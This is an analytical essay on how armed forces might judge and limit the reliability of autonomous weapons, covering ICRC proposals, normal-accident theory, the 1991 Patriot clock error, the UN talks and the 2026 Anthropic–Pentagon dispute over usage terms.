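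Nobody can test every combination of conditions. If terrain, weather, light, civilian traffic and enemy countermeasures each came in only four varieties, there would be 1,024 combinations. Whoever draws up a list of approved conditions must therefore either forbid the weapon in most of them or judge that some untested combinations are close enough to tested ones. The second option still requires a good deal of judgement, though from engineers who have the full test data.

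ARI also proposes that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and keep gaining understanding until about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them, a task very different from operating an air-defence console. ARI also says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot really assess and override a recommendation, which suggests that five seconds is too short. It describes the figure as a bare minimum that does not guarantee meaningful oversight.

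### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has proposed limits that would apply to every country's weapons. In 2021 it recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. One is any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other is any weapon that people design or use to attack human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended several restrictions:

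- on targets, such as attacking only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use;
- on situations, such as keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present;
- on how people and the weapon work together, so that someone can supervise it and switch it off in time.

The restriction on targets would allow attacks on tanks but not bridges, so the weapon would not have to determine how anyone was using the target.

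The limits on duration, area and scale resemble the settings that a commander already chooses at activation, and they can reduce the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of drones watches 50 square kilometres for four hours. Two civilian vehicles an hour pass through each square kilometre, and the drones mistake 1% of them for tanks. The drones will meet about 400 civilian vehicles and wrongly attack about four. If a rule confines them to 10 square kilometres and one hour, they will meet about 20, and the expected number of wrong attacks falls to 0.2.

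As with the school buses, the share of attacks that are wrong might not change, because the drones would also meet fewer tanks. But a limit on scale also caps the number of wrong attacks. If the unit may launch only two drones, it can make at most two, even if the 1% figure from the tests was badly mistaken.

Some of the ICRC's limits do not depend on tests. The ICRC would oppose using an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers even if tests showed that it recognised them more accurately than infantry do, partly because it objects on ethical grounds to machines making life-and-death decisions about people. A commander who accepts only limits based on reliability could agree with the restrictions on area and time but reject this ban.

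### Corn's argument about procurement

For most weapons, a legal review before fielding is only a first step, because people then decide when, where and how to use them. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the law professor Geoffrey Corn (2016) argues that with "truly autonomous" weapons, armed forces would have to secure compliance with the law mainly during development and procurement, rather than during use. Commanders would use these weapons according to criteria that others had set, but would otherwise have very little influence on how the weapons fought. By "truly autonomous", Corn means weapons that could reason about targets much as a soldier does, and he did not expect armed forces to be able to buy them in the foreseeable future.

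Corn reaches this conclusion by comparing the weapon to a soldier, who also exercises independent judgement. Armies trust soldiers because initial training gives them discipline and their commanders keep training, guiding and correcting them afterwards. A truly autonomous weapon would be more like a replacement sent into battle straight from basic training. Corn thinks even this comparison is too favourable to the weapon, because a new soldier starts absorbing the unit's attitudes on arrival. The commander therefore has to take the weapon's judgement largely on trust.

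Before armed forces field an autonomous weapon, Corn wants them to define its task and purpose precisely, such as finding and suppressing enemy air defences, along with any limits on its use. National authorities should set standards of compliance and refuse to field any weapon that fails them. Lawyers who understand the technology should also review each weapon against its intended use before it is fielded. Corn thinks the defined task should restrict how the weapon is used, just as an army would, where feasible, avoid sending a unit trained for high-intensity combat on a peacekeeping mission.

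Corn would require more confidence in an autonomous weapon than in a soldier, though not perfection, since no army can guarantee that its soldiers will never break the law. He gives two reasons. Commanders can do little to improve the weapon once they have it, and experts can examine software for faults that would stay hidden in a person. The second reason is weaker than it was in 2016, because Corn expected specialists to be able to "debug" the artificial intelligence, and that is easier with written rules than with the learned ones that worry ARI. If experts cannot inspect the software's reasoning, they must rely more on trials, so it matters more how closely those trials match the battlefield.

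Corn would also change who answers for failures. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes that they should have known their subordinates would commit. Corn would extend this liability to the official who approved an autonomous weapon, if the weapon's attack violated the law and the approval process was objectively inadequate. If a commander reasonably relied on a test report that omitted a drone's tendency to attack buses, existing law might leave nobody to punish. Corn's proposal would bring scrutiny to the official who accepted the report. He concedes that the current doctrine doesn't cover such officials, who rarely command the people or weapons concerned.

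Corn's own examples show why the place of use still matters. The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles close to a ship, and the anti-personnel landmine both lack any real ability to tell soldiers from civilians. Most states have banned the landmine, while the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm. Corn attributes the difference to their surroundings, because almost anything that triggers a Phalanx at sea is an attack, but anyone may step on a mine. For weapons like these, a certificate is of little use unless it specifies where the weapon may operate, and the commander's choice of place still greatly affects the result. Corn's shift towards procurement would be complete only for weapons that can handle many kinds of places on their own.

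He opposes a ban because he thinks commanders will want these weapons and the law loses credibility if it forbids useful weapons that could comply with it. But he thinks commanders may be slower to adopt them than campaigners fear. US doctrine relies on trust between commanders and subordinates who understand the purpose of an order, and officers may be unwilling to trust a machine they did not help train.

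### Open ocean and city streets

Some soldiers think the use of autonomous weapons should depend on the setting. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026) uses the case in *We Shot the Wrong People* to argue that, in close ground combat, people should keep the decision to kill.

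He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter and sensors can tell objects apart fairly easily. In a city street during a battle, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers interpret such a scene from behaviour and context, but he thinks software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He doesn't expect more data or computing power to let software interpret scenes as soldiers do.

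Ramos's own case is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a trained person with good information made the mistake. He says the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor reports and pointed out contradictions. That supports using software to advise a commander, but it does not show that the commander would decide better than a machine. His contrast between the sky and the street is more persuasive, because it gives a reason to expect a weapon's errors to rise with clutter, and testers could measure whether they do. If a future weapon did well in realistic urban trials, a limit based on evidence would have to be relaxed, but Ramos would keep his because he believes the weapon would still lack judgement.

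"Open ocean" is also too broad for a list of tested conditions. A Phalanx reaches only a few kilometres, so it can't hit an airliner at cruising height, but the warship's longer-range missiles could. The captain under a civil air route is at sea, but the airspace overhead is cluttered, so the captain needs a limit that mentions air traffic.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a manufacturer tried to set a limit itself. The AI company Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with its Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation, but its terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic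 three days to agree.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive stressed the company's support for using AI in national defence. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical, but that current frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. The company would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but said the department had not accepted. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported that Anthropic also complained that the latest contract wording made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two prohibited uses.

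On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". He argued, as an appeals court later described it, that AI models with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. In air defence terms, he was worried about missing threats, while Anthropic was worried about firing at the wrong targets. They also disagreed about who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, while the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it could use a product it had bought.

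Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a risk. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned the court again on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

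The rulings concern the government's powers over a supplier, so they don't settle whether Anthropic was right about reliability. A developer knows a lot about how its models fail, and a refusal that costs it business is some evidence that it is sincere. But a statement about frontier systems in general gives a commander little guidance on a particular weapon, and developers have released newer models since February. A certificate would have to name the version, the task and the conditions, and someone would have to renew it.

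### Whose reliability?

The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that reliability does not depend on the weapon alone. His example is a rifle, which jams less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less often in a swamp than in a sandy desert. But a marine who keeps sand out of the mechanism may get better results in the desert than an untrained person gets in a laboratory. Wood therefore finds it too vague to ask whether the rifle is reliable, and would ask whether it is reliable for a given task and a given user.

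An autonomous weapon needs more support staff than a rifle does. Technicians maintain it, specialists deal with software faults, and crews load and launch it. The weapon performs better if these people respond quickly to jamming. Users also differ in how well they can predict what a weapon will do, just as an owner can often predict a dog's behaviour better than a stranger can. Laboratory tests cannot capture all of this, so Wood rejects blanket conclusions that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use.

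Wood's objection defeats a certificate that rates the weapon once and treats the rating as valid everywhere. It is much weaker against a list of tested conditions, which exists because performance varies. The authority could add personnel requirements to the list. It could certify a weapon only with crews who have passed a test on it, and suspend the certificate if the unit lost its software specialist.

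Some of Wood's own examples support fixed limits. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source within its field of search, and generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If someone fires it where both are operating and it hits the civilian one, Wood says the missile has behaved predictably and the user has been negligent. A rule against firing it near civilian transmitters would prevent the same mistake without relying on each user to remember the risk. Wood also thinks it could be permissible to send a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench unsupervised. But he assumes that the trench is purely military and that the system works only within a narrow area and period, which are two of the limits the ICRC wants.

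His argument is most damaging where conditions change quickly. A weapon that was reliable an hour ago may become unreliable in a sandstorm, and someone on the spot has to decide whether present conditions, such as the thickness of the dust, match those on a list written months earlier. Fixed limits therefore narrow the commander's question to whether this place and this crew resemble the ones in the trials, but the commander still has to answer it.

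The limits will also sometimes be too strict. An excellent crew might use a weapon safely in conditions that the authority has ruled out for an average one. But if commanders may make exceptions for excellent crews, a commander who wrongly believes their crew is excellent could make one too. A reasonable compromise is to let the commander tighten the limits at any time, but to require a more senior officer with access to the test data to approve any loosening and record the reason. This would work badly if the senior officer approved every request, or took an hour to answer when an incoming missile was 90 seconds away. The authority therefore has to settle the limits for urgent defence, including any exceptions, before the ship sails.

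### The UN talks

No treaty yet sets limits specifically for autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, with a "draft protocol" ready by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted one in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

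On 21 November the conference agreed to a weaker plan, under which a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing law of war already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough.

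The Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, governments would still have to adopt it, and it would bind only those that ratified it. Until then, a commander's fixed limits will come from existing law, national policy and orders from superior officers.

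## The case that some systems are too complex to judge

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that nobody can work out beforehand how some systems will behave. He developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It challenges both people who trust the commander's judgement and people who prefer fixed limits, because both assume that somebody can predict how a weapon will behave. If the theory holds for autonomous weapons, even a prudent officer with a thorough test report will fail to foresee some serious accidents.

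### Normal accidents

Anything in a system can fail, including the design, the equipment and the operators, so engineers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. It may be very rare, but he calls it normal because the possibility is an inescapable part of the system.

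Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes how a repair tag covered one indicator light and another light malfunctioned. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was shut, and more than two hours to discover that another was stuck open. Meanwhile they followed their training, which made the accident worse.

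Perrow thinks a system is prone to such accidents only if it has two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means the parts affect each other in ways operators cannot easily see or predict. In a chemical plant, waste heat from a late stage may warm an earlier one, so a fault in the late stage can affect the earlier one. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Typical signs of complexity are feedback loops, components that serve several functions, and operators who depend on indirect information.

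The other property is tight coupling, which means the system has little slack: its steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and operators can use only the substitutes that designers have provided. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because engineers can understand how it fails even if they can't stop the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, it can fail in ways that operators don't expect and have no time to deal with.

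### A warship's air defences

The warship off the hostile coast has both properties when its air-defence system is in automatic mode. The radar may detect objects, help classify them and guide the interceptors, so one fault in it can affect all three tasks. The software also uses replies from friendly transponders, and a data link brings in tracks from other ships. The crew has to infer what is in the sky from symbols on a screen.

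Suppose a fighter returns from a strike with a broken transponder. The crew of a warship expects this and labels its track as friendly by hand. But another ship is tracking the same fighter, and a small navigation error makes it report the position a few kilometres off, so the software shows two aircraft and the friendly label ends up on the false track. Then the enemy jams the warship's radar in that direction. When the radar finds the fighter again, the fighter is descending quickly towards the ship, without a label or a transponder reply, and the system fires at it. The crew could have dealt with any of these problems separately, but in the seconds before the system fired, nobody had time to compare positions with the other ship.

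Testers could have tried broken transponders, navigation errors and jamming separately without discovering the danger. If a system can have 100 minor faults, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Tight coupling and complexity also create a conflict over who should be in charge. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be immediate and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But complexity requires local control, because the operators are the ones who notice small, odd failures. In air defence, a regional headquarters may know where every friendly aircraft should be, while only the sailor at the console notices that a label has jumped from one track to another.

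An enemy makes all this worse by looking for ways to make a weapon fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant, as Scharre points out, wants it to run safely. The enemy can jam sensors, send false signals, or exploit predictable behaviour, for example by flying decoys beside the civil air route. A source's good record is then weaker evidence than it seems. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank whose usually reliable data feed shows civilians in front of a target. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there anyway. The soldier's belief is reasonable but true only by luck, because the feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty.

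Automatic systems on opposite sides can also interact in ways that neither side planned. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when a leading US share index lost nearly 10% within minutes and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges have since introduced automatic pauses in trading, but nobody can impose a pause on two navies at war.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that accidents are inevitable in systems of this kind. That is a claim about the long run. As a hypothetical example, suppose a ship has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each night it spends in automatic mode. A captain could reasonably consider that risk small for one night. If 100 ships do the same every night for a year, the chance of at least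 one accident is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰⁰, or about 97%. The navy should therefore expect an accident during the year, even though each captain can reasonably think one unlikely on any given night.

But Perrow's theory does not provide the 1 in 10,000 figure that the captain would need to compare the risk of automatic mode with the danger from missiles. It is also hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any long safe record by saying the accident has not happened yet. Perrow became somewhat more optimistic about large networks after 1 January 2000, when many computers failed to handle the new date but the failures stayed isolated. Linking more ships and sensors does not necessarily couple them tightly.

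### How far a failure can spread

Since some failures will happen anyway, Scharre also asks how much damage a weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on how destructive it is, how fast and how far it can attack, how much ammunition it carries, and how long people take to notice the problem and intervene. Roughly, if a weapon makes *r* wrong attacks a minute and someone stops it after *d* minutes, it will have made *r* × *d* wrong attacks, unless it runs out of ammunition first. At six a minute, a weapon whose crew takes two minutes to stop it would make 12. If the commander had loaded only four rounds, it could make at most four.

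Scharre compares several weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area, can search for more than two and a half hours before diving into a radar. If the software mistakes civilian radars for enemy ones, the Harpy is more likely to come across one, but each weapon can hit only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking civilian radars until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone needed a person's approval before each shot, that person could stop it after the first mistake.

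Identical weapons also share flaws. Suppose a force launches 100 drones a day, and each has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target. If their errors are independent, the force should expect about one wrong attack a day and will practically never see ten. Suppose instead that a single software flaw makes all 100 drones attack wrong targets under conditions that occur on one day in 100. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but the force might see none for 99 days and then 100 in one day. A commander who knows only the average cannot tell which case applies, and could mistake three months without a wrong attack for evidence that the drones are safe.

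People also make mistakes, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one at the same time. This is an advantage of human decisions, though crews with the same training may share a bad habit. Shared software has an advantage too, because a unit that finds a fault can warn all the others, and one correction can fix every copy.

### What nobody knows about the weapon

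According to Cummings (2026), most AI in weapons still follows rules that people wrote, although developers are working hard to add systems that learn from data. Written rules do not make a large program predictable. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At the lowest rate, it would still have about 2,000 errors, though many would probably be harmless.

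Learned systems are also opaque, which is one of ARI's worries, and their mistakes can look very strange to people. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers showed image-recognition networks pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The experiment shows that a network can recognise ordinary objects well and still fail in ways a person watching it would not expect. It does not show how often a current weapon would make such a mistake, because those networks are now old.

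It helps to separate three things that a commander might mean by calling a weapon risky:

- A known risk has a measured probability. If 1 in 100 interceptors failed to launch in thousands of firings under similar conditions, the commander can allow for that.
- An unknown probability belongs to a failure that people have identified but cannot reliably measure. An enemy might copy a friendly transponder signal, for example, but nobody knows how likely that is tonight.
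- An unforeseen failure is one that nobody has thought of, so it doesn't appear in any estimate.

Estimates of an unknown probability can differ widely. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Scharre thinks the engineers were closer, because NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, fewer than 100 missions later. A commander given a single reassuring figure should therefore ask who produced it and whether the people who maintain the weapon agree.

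His example of an unforeseen failure is the first deployment of eight F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testers knew about the line but had not found out what the software would do there. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", partly because armed forces struggle to collect data that represent real combat. A commander can know that such failures exist without knowing what they are, and can only prepare to limit the damage, as Aquinas advised for rare accidents.

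### From unpredictability to prohibition

Supporters of a prohibition can base a legal argument on this complexity. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* notes that attacks with a very unreliable or unpredictable weapon may break the rule against indiscriminate attacks. To direct an autonomous weapon, a commander has to predict what it will attack. Complexity makes that prediction less reliable, and testing cannot fully fix the problem because there are too many combinations to try. On this view, states should ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict, as the Red Cross proposes, and restrict the rest.

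*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, applies similar reasoning to weapons that move around. The further they can travel, the harder it is for an operator to predict where and when they will attack, so PAX, like the Red Cross, wants limits on how long and over what area they can operate. Such limits would also reduce the damage from an unforeseen failure, which makes them easier to defend than a rule that depends on measuring predictability.

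Perrow would abandon some systems and sharply scale back or redesign others. He reserves these remedies for systems that could cause a catastrophe, such as killing hundreds of people at once. A long-range missile fired at an airliner could do that, but a small drone with one warhead usually could not. A commander can apply milder versions of the same remedies for one night by choosing the system's mode and settings.

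According to Scharre, complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but it is hard to know where those conditions end. He therefore considers it a misunderstanding to call such systems simply unpredictable. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would have to specify how much uncertainty is too much. Scharre doesn't call for a ban, but he thinks the military need must be quite high to justify the risk.

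Banning autonomous weapons would not end system accidents either. Perrow describes a case in which two US fighters shot down two helicopters full of peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past to look at them before firing. The shootdown resulted from many small mistakes by people and organisations. If complexity alone justified a ban, much of the warfare in which people choose every target would have to be banned too. The better argument for treating autonomous weapons differently is that they can repeat a mistake faster and more often.

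### Organisations with few accidents

Supporters of high-reliability theory try to explain how some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few accidents. They emphasise training, backups, learning from near misses, and a commitment to safety at every level. They also describe organisations in which senior people normally decide but experienced operators take over when something goes wrong. This arrangement is a direct answer to the conflict Perrow sees between central and local control.

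The US Navy's submarine force is one of the best examples. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it started SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By October 2003 the Navy had lost only one more submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under the programme. Submarine technology also changed a great deal, so SUBSAFE may not explain all of the improvement. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that trying harder makes little difference.

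Armed forces may not be able to do the same for autonomous weapons. Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to apply SUBSAFE's standards to every such weapon across many services and countries. Learning from near misses also requires people to report them, and Cummings writes that militaries are not open about performance problems. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and found high-reliability theory inadequate. In his account, the organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents because they were protecting their own interests.

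Sagan also argued that backups can do more harm than good. At the least, they help less than they seem to if one event can disable them all. Suppose a ship has two ways to identify an aircraft, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each one's failures come from jamming that disables both, they fail together about once in 1,000 cases. A captain who hears that a system has two independent checks should ask whether anything could disable both.

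### Accidents that begin in software development

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both theories start too late because they concentrate on what armed forces do with a system after receiving it, by which time contractors and procurement officials have made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

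Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers write the requirements, design and build the system, and let its users test it only near the end. This leads to accidents because controls may confuse users, developers may not find out how crews will really operate the system, and faults that crews find may be too expensive to fix.

His cases include the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's navigation system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. In its backup mode, crew members at different stations could take control of the steering, and they became confused about who had it. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for people. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. By contrast, the Air Force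 developed its flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul evacuation with constant feedback from users, and engineers fixed an overload within 12 hours.

This makes some accidents look much more preventable than normal accident theory suggests. But Ding examines only four cases, all American, and grants that several causes overlapped in the accidents. He also thinks one of the Patriot's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft fits normal accident theory fairly well. The waterfall method was typical of military software, so it must also have produced many systems that never had a serious accident. Perrow similarly criticizes accident investigators for blaming the conditions they find without checking how often the same conditions were harmless elsewhere.

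A captain cannot redesign the software but can ask whether crews helped develop it and which known faults the developers have left unfixed. The answers could reveal a danger that does not show up in the average test result.

### The failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, traced this failure to an error in how the software calculated time.

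When a Patriot's radar detected something like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and examined only that region of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, which an internal clock counted in tenths of a second. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, but the computer could store only 24 bits, so it used a number that was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

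Each tenth of a second therefore lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying the two gives an error of 0.3433 seconds. The auditors calculated how far the range gate would have moved:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
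| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply that the Scud was travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that the auditors give elsewhere, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large. After about 20 hours, the radar was searching the wrong area.

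The prediction depended on the time between two radar detections, which the computer calculated by subtracting one clock reading from the other. The errors in the two readings would have almost cancelled if both had been converted in the same way. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, by the computer scientist Robert Skeel, explains that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate way of converting the time but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

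So an improvement interacted badly with old code, much as Perrow would expect. But the Patriot Project Office in Alabama knew of the problem before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

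Ding denies that this was a normal accident, since specialists understood the cause and had a fix. He is right about the two weeks before the attack. The developers had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, and officials assumed that nobody was running it for much longer. Better contact with the crews would have corrected that assumption. Better reporting would have helped too, so high-reliability theory also explains part of the failure. Israeli commanders had used data recorders, but US commanders had refused them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

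Even with a working clock, the Patriot battery might not have saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the project manager's main documents did not support his claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of Scuds. But the battery would have had a chance to engage the Scud.

Before 21 February, the battery's commander could hardly have known about the conversion error, but could have known that a Patriot built to run for a few hours in one place was now running for days. That was a reason to ask whether anyone had tested it for that long. After the warning, the commander could also have asked how many hours counted as "very long". The Israeli data contained the answer, since a 20% shift in eight hours implies a 50% shift in 20 hours, the point at which the system stopped tracking Scuds. GAO found that Army officials had never used the data to work this out. Restarting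 the computer reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds, so restarting it every eight hours would have interrupted protection for at most four and a half minutes a day.

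## The case that holding back is also a risk

At Dhahran a faulty Patriot system did not fire. A working system can also fail to fire in time if the commander keeps it in semi-automatic mode and the crew is too slow. Some philosophers, lawyers and officials therefore argue that refusing autonomy, or delaying it until every test is complete, also leads to deaths. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, for example, criticizes Directive 3000.09 for setting out a slow approval process without ever mentioning a moral duty to protect US troops.

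### Attacks too fast or too numerous to approve

Extra staff would do little to help a crew with 90 seconds to stop a missile, because the delay is the time one person takes to notice the track and decide.

An operator would have time to judge any one slower weapon, but perhaps not all of them when many arrive together. According to CSIS, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or about 170 a day. Suppose 60 drones cross a battery's field of fire in ten minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each one and approve a shot. The operator can approve only 30 shots, so the other 30 drones get through even if the interceptors never miss.

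A second operator would solve that problem. Selecting the drones as a specific group might also solve it, and the directive still counts that as semi-autonomous. The argument from numbers is therefore weaker than the argument from speed, unless trained operators are scarce. The argument from numbers is also strong when drones arrive among other aircraft and nobody can safely approve them as a group, but automatic mode is most likely to hit the wrong target in those conditions.

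### Jammed links

Most drones need a continuous radio link to a human operator. If the enemy jams the link, or hills or the curve of the Earth block it, most of them crash or drift off course. CSIS considers this dependence their critical weakness. A force that insists on remote control may therefore have no usable drones once the enemy starts jamming. Remote control also requires more people, and a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically occupies three to six.

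A drone that loses its link could fly home, carry on towards a target that the operator had already selected, or look for a new target. Only a drone that looks for a new target is autonomous in the directive's sense, so a force can overcome some jamming without using autonomous weapons. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine.

Full autonomy is most useful when the operator cannot select a target before the link to the drone fails, for instance because enemy launchers keep moving. But the jamming that stops an operator from steering the drone also stops anyone from calling it back. A commander who chooses autonomy for this reason can't count on correcting a mistake later, and so needs tighter limits on where and how long the drone can operate.

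### Soldiers who could be out of danger

The philosopher Bradley Strawser based a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft on his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Roughly, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to "potentially lethal risk" unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

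Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the principle, but the philosopher Erich Riesen applies it to them in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. A drone pilot in Nevada is already about as physically safe as a soldier can be, but Riesen argues that soldiers also face psychological harm and the guilt of having killed wrongly, and that the state should spare them these too. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, its designers, testers and regulators may share the blame. Riesen thinks this is better than leaving it all with one young soldier, just as mild pain for many people is better than agony for one.

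Riesen requires that the weapon follow the laws of war as well as the average system in which a human makes the decisions, and he still blames a commander who knowingly uses it in conditions it was not designed for. He says that sharing the blame will not change how the weapon behaves. But sharing the blame might make the officer who activates the weapon less careful, and the weapon's safety depends partly on that officer.

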